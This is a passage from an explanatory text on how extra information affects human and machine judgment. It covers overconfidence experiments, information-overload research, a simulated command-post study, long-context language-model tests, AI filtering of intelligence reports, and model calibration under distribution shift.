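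People are poor at noticing when several reports repeat a single source. In four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion that several reports had taken from one source as in a conclusion supported by several independent sources. This was true even of participants who had just said that independent sources were more believable.

More information also gives people more material for a story. According to The Health Care Blog, football experts turn separate measures into general impressions, such as how good a team's passing attack is. With 30 measures that don't all agree, they can select the ones that fit their impression, as Heuer saw intelligence analysts do.

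Share-price charts offer almost unlimited material for stories. Fischhoff and Slovic reproduce two rules from a guide to chart reading that, with hindsight, let a reader take the same small price movement as a sign of either a rise or a fall. One of the two researchers took a course in reading such charts, and after eight sessions and 83 cues the instructor still had many more to cover.

Chance patterns may also raise confidence, though the experiments didn't show that they do. If someone has many possible cues and few past cases, some cue will probably match those cases by luck. In one version of the random-election experiment, participants had the records of 20 precincts in four elections. The chance that at least one precinct had backed all four winners was about 72%. (Fischhoff and Slovic give 33%, but each of the 20 precincts had a 1 in 16 chance of doing so.) Participants who knew the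 winners could have relied on such a precinct, but they were no more confident than those who didn't know them. Fischhoff and Slovic still thought that chance patterns could mislead people, but they didn't think that people commonly look for them.

### How strong the evidence is

Slovic's study is better evidence about confidence than about accuracy. All eight handicappers became more confident, which would happen only once in 256 such studies if confidence were as likely to fall as to rise. At each level of information, the eight made 320 picks across 40 races, and about 54 were right. With numbers this small, an improvement of two or three percentage points would be hard to tell from luck. For a single handicapper, one extra winner changes the score by 2.5 points.

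The design also made it likely that accuracy would stay flat. The handicappers received their favourite variables first, so an expert who chose well would gain little from the other 35. Horse races may also be too unpredictable for anyone to do much better than 17% from such charts, in which case the handicappers did not waste the extra information. Scoring them only on first place could have hidden an improvement in how well they ranked the other horses. But none of this justifies their growing confidence, because people who know they have already seen their best five variables should become only slightly surer when they see the rest.

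A more difficult objection is that the handicappers and the football experts judged the same event several times. People who are given new data and asked again how confident they are may feel they should give a higher number. This objection applies less to the basketball experiments, which compared people who knew the team names with people who didn't. Knowing the names still raised the fans' confidence.

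More information sometimes improves accuracy enough to justify greater confidence. The labelled handwriting samples raised accuracy by 24 points and confidence by 10, and people did somewhat better than chance with even one labelled pair. In a 1986 experiment, people estimated quantities and gave a range for each that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. Their ranges were too narrow, but less so with more information, because their estimates improved and they widened their ranges.

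Gamblers outside the laboratory also do better than Slovic's eight subjects might suggest. Johnson, O'Brien and Sung examined the probabilities that bettors gave to 16,344 horses in 1,671 races. They found that bettors used effective rules of thumb to simplify changing information, even when that information was restricted. Bettors risk their own money and soon learn who won, while intelligence analysts seldom get such clear feedback.

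The kind of information probably explains much of the difference between these results. The labelled samples taught people which features of handwriting go with which continent, whereas the handicappers already knew how to read a racing chart and received more entries from it. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also improved when they received contextual information, presumably because the image did not contain it.

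### Asking people to consider every outcome

A natural remedy for overconfidence is to make people divide 100% probability among all the possible outcomes, so that they have to think about the ones they had ignored. Earlier researchers found that the ranges implied by these probabilities were wider than the ranges other people stated directly, and contained the right answer more often.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the measurement method had produced this result. People asked to spread points across a row of boxes may feel obliged to put a few in each, even in boxes they consider impossible, which widens the range without making them less sure. Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way.

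In one of ten preregistered studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in an upcoming game. Some then divided 100% among eight score brackets, from "6 points or fewer" to "43 points or more", some gave a range, and others did neither. Everyone rated how confident they were that their guess was within five points of the actual score and estimated the probability that it was. They could also take 20 cents for certain or bet on their guess for a chance to win 40 cents.

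Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier research, but across the ten studies, dividing up the probabilities usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. In the football study, participants had already made their guesses, so the exercise couldn't have improved them. Three other studies tried to lower people's confidence, but every method failed or backfired. The data best fitted the explanation that dividing up the probabilities reinforces what people already believe. A person who gives most of the points to the boxes around their own guess then sees that guess at the peak of the distribution.

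In the football study, the width of the ranges people gave was also almost uncorrelated with their willingness to bet (−0.05), while the other confidence measures correlated with it at 0.28. The 1986 experiment measured overconfidence by such ranges, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

In these studies, online participants built their own distributions about sport and other people's preferences. A duty officer who fills in a form with probabilities for each possible enemy action is doing something similar, and may finish it surer of their original view. The mayor of the river town instead reads a distribution from a flood model, whose figures can contradict what the mayor already believed.

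## Information overload, and whether AI relieves it

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can use, so their decisions stop improving or get worse. The Jerusalem Post's case for military AI rests largely on the idea that software can relieve this overload. The idea is true only if people gain little from extra reports and software gains more.

*A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (Eppler and Mengis, 2003) reviews 97 articles on overload from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation research. Under the classic definition, people are overloaded when a task requires more information than they can process, usually within a given time. Twenty reports can therefore overload a dispatcher with one minute to read them but not an analyst with a whole afternoon. Other researchers define overload by how people feel, and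 ask them about stress or confusion. People can be overloaded under the first definition without feeling it, because they sometimes use less of their information without noticing.

### The inverted U

The best-known claim about overload is that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, so a graph of decision quality against information looks like an upside-down U. Eppler and Mengis trace the idea to work that Schroder, Driver and Streufert published in 1967.

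The original curve came from a 1965 experiment in which Streufert and Schroder had groups play a tactical game about invading an island and varied how much information each group received. They counted how many of a group's decisions built on one another, and this number rose and then fell as the amount of information increased. The count didn't measure decision quality, because a group could make elaborately connected decisions that were still bad.

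In 1996 the accounting researcher E. R. Iselin explained why quality might follow a similar curve. Each relevant item reduces uncertainty but also takes effort to absorb. Later items tend to reduce uncertainty less, so the effort eventually outweighs the benefit. Irrelevant items take effort without reducing uncertainty, so even the first one should lower quality.

*Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (Jacoby, Speller and Berning, 1974) describes an early experiment with 192 housewives that varied the number of brands on offer and the amount of information about each. The results tended to confirm that consumers can use only a limited amount of information effectively.

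Critics soon disputed such findings, among them J. Edward Russo in 1974 and Malhotra and colleagues in 1982. One problem is that shoppers are less likely to pick the best brand by luck when there are more brands. Suppose they pick the brand that suits them best 50% of the time when there are 4 brands and 40% of the time when there are 16. This drop in accuracy looks like overload, but a shopper choosing blindly would be right 25% of the time with 4 brands and 6% with 16, so these shoppers went from twice as good as chance to more than six times as good. Missing the best brand may also matter less when there are 16, because the second-best of 16 may well suit them better than the best of 4.

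Keller and Staelin tried again in 1987, looking at both the quantity and average quality of information, and concluded that consumers do get overloaded. Meyer and Johnson (1989), in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models*, replied that the same method could have produced similar results even if consumers could process unlimited information.

Reviewers have mostly accepted the inverted-U hypothesis in some form. Eppler and Mengis call it controversial but "finally confirmed". *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality* (Hwang and Lin, 1999) combined 31 experiments in which people predicted whether companies would go bankrupt. It found that both a greater variety of information and repeated information could lower accuracy.

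The individual experiments are less uniform. In some, performance rose and then fell, and in others it fell steadily or didn't change. In a 1980 experiment by Casey, people predicted bankruptcies better when they received balance sheets and income statements along with financial ratios, but adding the notes to the accounts didn't improve their predictions further. In 1990, Chewning and Harrell asked people to judge companies from four, six or eight figures. About a third showed signs of overload. Without realising it, they used fewer figures when they had eight than when they had six. The others used more figures each time they were given more, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

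The effect of more information on confidence also varies across studies. *Decision Quality and Information Load* (1987) reports that people given more information made worse decisions and were more confident in them, but confidence did not change in most accounting experiments that measured it.

Supervising machines can overload people too. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a simulation in which operators directed Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators with 16 missiles performed clearly worse, and knew less about what was going on, than operators with 8 or 12. Air traffic control studies have found a similar limit at about 16 aircraft. The limit varies with the task, the time available and the operator's training.

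### Searching for targets on a grid

In 2016 a team from the US Army Research Laboratory and several universities published two experiments on information overload in a simulated command post. They also measured how much someone could have gained by using the information perfectly, which few overload studies do.

Participants looked at a map of 14 by 14 squares on which a new hidden target appeared every 15 seconds. Text reports gave its position, such as D2, and the participant could send any of four units to search. A unit took three seconds to cross a square and captured the target if it entered the right square. Targets never moved and stayed on the map until captured.

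Every report was relevant, but each had only a 50% chance of being right. A wrong report was off by exactly one square, horizontally or vertically. Combining reports could therefore reveal the target's exact location. If one report placed the target at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8.

The 24 participants, civilian employees of the laboratory, did the task with one, five and nine reports per target, hunting 18 targets at each level. All the reports on a target arrived within 16 seconds and stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them.

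The last column of the table is a separate calculation based on the rules of the game. It gives the chance that the most probable square is the correct one, assuming the target is away from the map's edge and the reader makes no mistakes.

| Reports per target | Average time to capture | Perfect reader finds the right square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 seconds | 50% |
| 5 | 21.1 seconds | 98% |
| 9 | 21.1 seconds | 99.9% |

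The two-second differences in capture time could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is poor evidence that extra reports slowed people down. But people got no measurable benefit from the reports, which could have taken them from a 50-50 guess to near-certainty.

The flat results might have reflected a sensible strategy of sending a unit after the first report and ignoring the rest, because with targets appearing every 15 seconds, later reports might come too late to help. To test this, the team wrote a program, which they called an ideal observer, and gave it the same reports at the same moments. It sent the nearest unit towards the first reported position, recalculated the target's most probable position after each new report, and redirected the unit on the way if the reports showed that the target was elsewhere.

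The program captured targets much faster with five reports than with one, though the gain from five to nine was smaller. The later reports were therefore useful and arrived in time. The team scored people and the program on separate relative scales, so the comparison shows how much each gained from extra reports but not which was faster overall.

### Sharing everything with a partner

The second experiment used 28 pairs of student volunteers. In each pair, one player read the reports and marked likely positions on a shared map, and the other moved the units. In some pairs, each player saw only the information needed for their own job, while in the rest both players saw everything.

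Seeing everything made no significant difference to speed. But players who saw everything rated their situation awareness lower (3.04 versus 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 versus 3.76). The researchers suspect that players second-guessed their partners once they could see what the partners were working from. In some of these pairs, the player moving the units sometimes acted long before the partner marked a position and sometimes long after, and rounds with such erratic timing went more slowly.

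The team warns that the ratings may reflect confidence rather than awareness, because the players who felt less aware were no slower. If so, extra information lowered these players' confidence, whereas it raised that of Slovic's handicappers. Having a partner to disagree with may explain the difference.

The same experiment tested what happens when people are wrong about how reliable their sources are. Each target had four reports, two from each of two sources. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. In one round the screen labelled the sources correctly, in another it swapped the labels, and in a third it showed none.

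| Reliability labels | Average time to capture |
|---|---|
| Correct | 11.2 seconds |
| None | 13.2 seconds |
| Swapped | 17.0 seconds |

The gain from correct labels was too small to distinguish from chance, but swapped labels clearly slowed people down. The river town had the same problem with its silted gauge. If a control room can't keep the reliability figure for each source up to date, it may do better to leave those figures out.

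Participants in the game had training, a clear goal and only relevant reports, and they did not have to rely on memory. A command post adds fatigue, irrelevant traffic, moving targets and enemy deception, all of which should make overload worse. But the participants were not intelligence officers, and people who did this work for months might learn to combine reports out of habit. Twenty-four people are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

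### Facts that rule out a plan

Information that bears directly on a decision can help people a great deal. In *Effects of information quality on decision making*, Lands (1980) asked 30 US military officers to plan the evacuation of 200 Americans from the embassy in Gaborone, Botswana, during a fictional uprising.

All the officers received maps, distances and a nine-month-old evacuation plan. Half also learned where an aircraft carrier was, that the city's airport and the border had closed, and that no other airport was available. The other half knew only roughly where the carrier was, were unsure about the border and read nothing about airports.

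Lands scored each officer's first and second choices for speed and safety, using safety ratings from a retired officer who had run embassy evacuations. A direct helicopter flight from the embassy received the top rating of 1, and an unprotected drive to the airport received 0. The better-informed officers averaged 10.75 points and the others 5.73, but the two groups were equally confident in their plans.

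The few added facts helped because each one ruled out a plan or made one possible. An officer who doesn't know that the airport has closed may reasonably plan to use it. In terms of Good's theorem, these facts changed the best act, whereas most of the extra figures in the bankruptcy experiments probably did not.

Lands acknowledges a weakness in the study, which used only one scenario, and helicopters happened to be the best answer in it. One participant read two paragraphs, said he was a helicopter man who would use helicopters whatever the situation, and benefited by accident.

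In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making*, Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella (1998) observed 29 senior Israeli air force commanders in 74 simulated air attacks. More complete information usually helped these commanders also. Under time pressure, however, it helped the top strategic commanders but not the mid-level field commanders, perhaps because the top commanders knew which information to look at.

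During the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the operators were overloaded with alarms but lacked critical information about the reactor. Cummings and colleagues recount that a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, while hundreds of alarms went off in a short time. The operators settled on several wrong explanations and ignored signs that didn't fit. They also had no indication that the valve was open, and no instrument showed how much coolant was in the core. With fewer alarms and a coolant gauge, they would have had time to think and could have seen that the reactor was losing water.

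### Machines that read long inputs

The ideal observer made use of reports that people could not, so software can relieve one kind of overload. But it had exact information about the reports' errors, which few real systems have. Each report had a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong one was off by a single square. Where engineers know a sensor's errors that well, a simple program can combine thousands of readings. Much of the information that reaches a headquarters is less orderly, such as transcripts, written reports and old documents, and developers now use large language models to read it.

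Early tests gave good reason to doubt that these models relieve information overload. The models retrieved facts less reliably from the middle of a long input than from its ends, and a single irrelevant sentence could disrupt their reasoning. A later test of 18 leading models found that performance generally declined as inputs grew longer, which the researchers called "context rot".

More recent results are mixed. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a study from March 2026, compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 and 96,000 words. Every model did worse with the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also made up answers more often when asked about things the documents didn't mention. The fabrication rate rose from 42% to 54% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air. A longer input also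 contains more material that resembles the answer, so the comparison can't show whether length itself caused the worse results.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separated the two effects using four Claude and GPT models, the most recent being an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. In one test, simple facts about who went where and who carried what were scattered through text from old books, and the models answered questions about them. Arjmandi then cut the combined text to a quarter of its length in two ways. One method removed only book text and kept every fact, while the other removed the middle regardless of what it contained.

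| Model | Full text | Careful cut | Careless cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 73% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 43% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 6% |

The figures are the share of correct answers, and those for the full text are averages of two runs. Irrelevant text barely lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, but lowered it by about 8 to 10 points for the weaker two. The careless cut lowered accuracy far more for all four, because it kept the full set of facts in fewer than 1% of cases.

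These results suggest that filtering a strong model's input may be riskier than leaving the clutter in, at least when the whole input fits in its context window. For the careful cut, Arjmandi also knew in advance which names, places and objects the important sentences would contain, which no working filter would know. Even so, in another test, where the models had to reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower after the careful cut, so some of the text that looked irrelevant may have been useful.

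The book text in Arjmandi's test was irrelevant but didn't contradict the facts. Liu (2026) tested the effect of contradictions in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, using five small open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the sentence with the right number. Liu tested one of the models with up to 32,000 tokens of surrounding text. It was right at least 96% of the time when that text was neutral, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when statements of the same form, some giving the river a different code, replaced the neutral text.

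Contradictions caused most of the drop in accuracy. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right at least 97% of the time when no other statement gave a code for the river, and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. Statements that gave codes for other things made little difference.

Liu's explanation is based on the weights that a language model computes for each piece of its input, which add up to 100%. Suppose the right statement has a raw score of 100 and each irrelevant word scores 0.01. A thousand irrelevant words add only 10, so the right statement keeps 91% of the weight. Adding one rival statement that also scores 100 cuts its share to 48%. The weight on the right statement predicted the models' errors far better than input length did. But Liu did not change the weights directly, so the experiment doesn't prove that they cause the errors.

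Liu also disputes earlier evidence that length alone does harm. In that work, researchers hid the filler text from the model but kept the gap it left, and performance still fell. When Liu repeated the procedure on the river task, one model's score fell 46 points with the filler hidden but did not fall with the same filler visible. Length can still do harm, though, as the same model's score on general exam questions fell from 59% to 36% when Liu padded them with about 4,000 tokens of blank space.

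Liu's contradiction test is harsh because it gives no credit for the answer a careful reader would give. Nothing in the input marks one of the river's codes as the true one, so that reader would say the sources disagree, but Liu measured only the probability the models gave to the planted number. The models are also much smaller than those a headquarters would use, and neither Liu nor Arjmandi tested a leading model on contradictory inputs.

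Contradictions are normal in sensor data. In the Army team's game, the reports on a target often disagreed, and the ideal observer could use the disagreements to locate it because its calculations accounted for how the sources went wrong. A language model that receives two conflicting reports without a record of how often each source errs has no sound basis for choosing between them. Developers can supply that record, but an incorrect one may mislead the model, much as the swapped labels misled the players.

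### When AI chooses what people see

When AI filters reports, it takes over the choice of which ones deserve attention. Overloaded analysts often make that choice badly, but they can go back to the reports they skipped. If they receive only the filter's selection, they can't see which reports it left out.

Suppose 2,000 reports reach a headquarters overnight, one of them is crucial, and the duty officer has time to read 100. An officer who picks reports at random has a 5% chance of reading the crucial one. A filter that puts the crucial report in its top 100 nine times out of ten raises the chance to 90%. Matching that without the filter would take 18 officers, each reading a different 100 reports.

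Now suppose tonight's crucial report is of a kind new to the filter, which puts such reports in its top 100 only 2% of the time. The officer would have a better chance of finding it by reading reports at random, but the screen would show 100 plausible reports whether or not the filter had missed the crucial one.

A filter can also fail even if it judges each report correctly. In the earlier example of five warning signs before a surprise attack, no sign on its own raised the probability of an attack above 0.3%. A filter that passed on only reports that raised it above 1% would discard all five, and the officer could never add them up. Software can avoid this by keeping a running total, as the ideal observer did, and discarding nothing until it has combined the evidence. It can do that only if an attack is among the hypotheses it tracks.

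Somebody has to choose the hypotheses a filter uses to select information. A filter built in 1941 to find signs of a Japanese advance southward might well have dropped the reports that pointed to Hawaii. A wrong mental model built into a filter misleads everyone who relies on it, rather than just one analyst's desk.

Users sometimes notice that a filter has removed too much. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed the details with light filtering, and the other used a search algorithm to narrow the options and showed them graphically. In early trials, military users generally agreed that the detailed display was too much work, but they felt that the graphical one left out details they needed to understand the problem. They could notice the omissions because they knew which details a missile plan involves, whereas a duty officer facing a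 new kind of attack would not know which details to look for.

Filters can rank reports instead of deleting them, but a busy officer will seldom look at the low-ranked ones. Regular random checks are more dependable. The duty officer could read the filter's top 80 reports and 20 drawn at random from the other 1,920. If 5% of those 1,920 mattered, the random 20 would include at least one that did on 64% of nights, and within a week the officer would almost certainly discover that the filter was ranking important reports too low. But if only one of the 1,920 mattered, the officer would have a 1% chance of finding it.

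## Calibration and distribution shift

A model that labels an image or forecasts a flood usually attaches a probability to its answer. People and software use these probabilities to decide which alerts to check, which reports to pass on and when to act. Developers can check how reliable the probabilities are by testing the model on cases with known answers. But the result may not hold after a distribution shift, when people use the model in conditions that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it.

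### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence of *p*, the share that are right is *p*:

P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

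ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy of bin *b* − average confidence of bin *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total number. Suppose a smoke-detection model has raised 200 alerts:

| Average confidence | Alerts | Real fires | Accuracy | Gap | Share of alerts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
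| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 20 points | 4 points |

The ECE is 9 points. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on particular kinds of cases, so the result of a calibration test may not hold when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every image, and half the images are clear and half hazy. If it is right about all the clear images and 60% of the hazy ones, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0. If 90% of the images in a later season are hazy, the same model's accuracy falls to 64% and its ECE rises to 16 points.

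### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose the river town floods after 20% of the days when it has to decide whether to evacuate. A model that forecast 20% on every such day would be perfectly calibrated but would never change the town's decision. The good gauge from the earlier example is also calibrated, but it raises the probability to 69% or lowers it to just under 3%, which reduces the town's expected loss from 10 to 4.6.

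The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, so lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.16 and the gauge about 0.075.

Developers can produce such a model without meaning to. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a language model to state its confidence in its answers to maths problems. One method gave an ECE of only 2.3 points, but a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Another method had almost the same ECE, 2.2 points, but gave the right answer higher confidence 80% of the time, a difference that the ECE alone would not show.

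### A forecast of 5% that should be 15%

The town should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. Suppose its model was trained on data from decades when the valley was farmland, and builders have since paved much of it, so rain reaches the river faster. On days when the model forecasts a 5% chance, floods now follow 15% of the time. The town stays because it expects to lose 5 units, but it loses 15 on average. Evacuating would have meant a loss of 10, so the inaccurate forecast leads the town to make the wrong decision.

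A larger error can do less harm. If the model forecast 40% when the true rate was 15%, it would be off by 25 points instead of 10, but the town would still correctly evacuate. This harmless error would add two and a half times as much to the ECE as the harmful one. A buyer therefore needs to know a model's error near the probabilities at which decisions change, as well as its average error.

The silted gauge had the same effect. When it gave no warning, the town assumed the flood risk was below 3%, but it was actually 12%.

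### Temperature scaling and ensembles

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident and popularised a simple correction called temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, *T*, before the conversion:

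probability of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If the score is 3 for smoke and 0 for cloud, the model gives smoke a probability of 95%. Dividing the scores by *T* = 2 lowers the probability to 82%. The most probable label stays the same, so the correction doesn't affect accuracy. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a few hundred labelled examples, then assume that the model will be overconfident to the same degree on future data.

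Part of the overconfidence comes from long training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked two image classifiers and a language model. Calibration was best early in training and then got worse, while accuracy improved only slightly. The usual training method rewards a model for moving the right label's probability towards 100%, even when the example is ambiguous. More passes through the same data can therefore raise confidence much more than accuracy, as extra variables did for Slovic's handicappers.

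Another common remedy is an ensemble, in which developers train several models separately from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three models give a label probabilities of 95%, 90% and 25%, the average is 70%. The method depends on the models disagreeing about cases poorly covered by their training data. If they make the same mistakes, the average will be as overconfident as the individual models, just as ten sensors with correlated errors provide only as much information as a few independent ones.

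Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested methods for estimating a model's uncertainty under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Temperature scaling worked well on data like the training data but often failed under even a moderate shift. Ensembles generally did better under shift.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and promises that the set will contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The procedure needs labelled examples that the model has not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of them:

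1. For each example, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right label from 1. The result measures how badly the model did.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new image, include every label whose probability is at least 30%, which is 1 − 0.7.

If the model gives 55% to "flooded field", 35% to "rice paddy" and 10% to "lake", the set contains the first two. The 90% guarantee holds because a new case of the same kind as the 99 is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places. This is true however good the model is, but it requires that the new case could just as well have been one of the 99, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The 90% is also an average, so a system can meet it while doing much worse on a difficult minority of cases.

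Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee often fails after a distribution shift. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, chose the threshold using exam questions from one subject and tested it on another. They tried all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects with 16 language models, mostly older ones. For several models, the prediction sets contained the right answer less than 90% of the time in over half of the pairs.

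Lin and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new questions. The sets then contained the right answer more often, mainly in the pairs where the standard method had failed, but they were somewhat larger. The method needs a batch of the new questions, though not their answers. It also has its own effective sample size. If the examples have weights *w*, they are worth

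(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

equally weighted ones. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 labelled images from exercises, but only ten resemble the war it is now fighting, and the other 990 each get a thousandth of the weight. The 1,000 images are then worth about 12. If only five resembled the war, the method would include every possible label in every set, which keeps the promise but gives the analyst no help.

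The promise can fail even when the data stay the same, if someone changes how the model runs. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models in 12 configurations, which differed in how far the model was compressed and in its temperature (the same *T* as above). On a collection of hard exam questions, with a target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90% of the time when the model ran in the same configuration for calibration and testing, but only 64% of the time on average, and 51% in the worst case, when the configurations differed. The effect was smaller on three other collections of questions, and in some cases the prediction sets contained the right answer more often than promised. An organisation that calibrates a model in a data centre and then compresses it to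 fit on a drone may therefore need to calibrate it again.

### Abstention

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, either by refusing to answer or by referring the case to a person. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, but on only 2 of the 10 where it is least confident. If it refers those 10 to a person, it is right on 78 of the remaining 90, or 87%. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, referring 10 cases would leave accuracy at about 80%. Abstention can work even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Developers who rely on abstention assume that this will still be true in new conditions.

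### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of these assumptions on sensor data. It compares 16 image encoders, which are models that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The team trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output without changing the encoder.

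Lehmann and colleagues used nine datasets. In four, the task is to classify a whole image, for example by type of land use. In the other five, it is to label every pixel, for example to outline buildings. They then corrupted the test images with simulated sensor noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. They also added simulated cloud and shadow to the four whole-image datasets, covering from about 20% of the pixels at the lowest level to nearly all of them at the highest. The table gives averages over these four datasets.

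| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, pretrained on satellite images | ECE, pretrained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 40 points | 24 points |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 56 points | 39 points |

Almost all of this error was overconfidence, so adding the accuracy to the average ECE gives a rough estimate of the encoders' average confidence, about 69% at level 3 and 65% at level 5. Confidence therefore hardly fell while accuracy dropped by more than half. The 15% accuracy is not a fault in the models, because nobody could identify a field through unbroken cloud. But an analyst who saw 65% confidence would have no reason to suspect that the image showed almost nothing except cloud.

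Sensor noise reduced accuracy even more, to 15% at level 3 and 8% at level 5. With motion blur, accuracy was still 47% at the highest level.

The encoders' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking at cloud level 3 (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order), so a buyer could not have used the clear images to pick the models that would be best calibrated under cloud. Swin-Tiny, an encoder pretrained on photographs, had the highest ECE on clear images and the lowest at every cloud level from 2 up.

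Lehmann and colleagues tried several remedies on the whole-image datasets:

- **Temperature scaling** made no useful difference. They fitted *T* on 400 clear images, because an operator usually has no labelled images from the new conditions. At cloud level 3, the average ECE of the satellite encoders went from 40.0 to 40.3 points, and that of the photograph encoders from 24.1 to 25.1.
- **Ensembles** of five classifiers helped some encoders and harmed others. At the highest cloud level, the change ranged from an improvement of 18 points to a deterioration of about 3. All five classifiers used the same encoder, so they shared its blind spots, and an ensemble of separately trained encoders might do better.
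- **A Gaussian-process classifier**, which is designed to express its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.
- **Abstention** stopped working. As the corruption got worse, the gain in accuracy from setting aside the least confident 10% of answers shrank to zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative.

The satellite encoders had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than the photograph encoders at every level of all three corruptions. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a satellite encoder's output changes too little when the image gets worse, so the classifier on top has no cue to lower its confidence. The measurements are consistent with this: on a scale where 1 means no change, the output for corrupted images scored about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the photograph encoders.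 But one satellite encoder, Panopticon, was among the least overconfident even though its output changed little. The two groups also differ in design, size and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of satellite data.

The team also trained the classifiers on different amounts of labelled data, from 1% to 75% of what was available. Calibration was worst with the least data, so more labelled examples help. But the test didn't vary the weather, so it doesn't show whether more clear images would improve calibration under cloud. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because temperature scaling also relied on clear images and failed.

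Satellite-model developers rarely check any of this. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that introduce such models, and none reported a measure of calibration in this sense. The field's main benchmarks leave it out as well. Where the word "calibration" appeared in the papers, it referred to adjusting the satellite's instruments.

The clouds were simulated and the encoders were frozen, so real weather or further training might give different results. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark of real changes in place, sensor and time, on which eight satellite models lost roughly 15 to 20% of their accuracy. In the Moroccan cereal test, some pretrained models performed far better than others when applied to a new region. Neither EarthShift nor the cereal test measured the models' confidence.

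### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Good calibration can partly carry over to new tasks. Finlay and colleagues train a language model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. Training rewards the first figure for matching the share of several attempts that succeed, and the second for matching whether this particular answer is right. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model only on maths problems, then tested it on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

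| Questions | Right answers after confidence training | ECE before training | ECE after training for right answers only | ECE after training for confidence as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82% | 14 points | 16 points | 2 points |
| GPQA | 58% | 25 points | 40 points | 3 points |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 30 points | 42 points | 11 points |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 89 points | 94 points | 40 points |

The maths row makes the results look slightly too good, because the team used the same questions to choose which version of the model to report. The other rows don't have this problem, and they show that a model can learn something general about when it is likely to be wrong. But the error that remained after training was larger on questions that were harder for the model, and on SimpleQA its confidence was still far too high.

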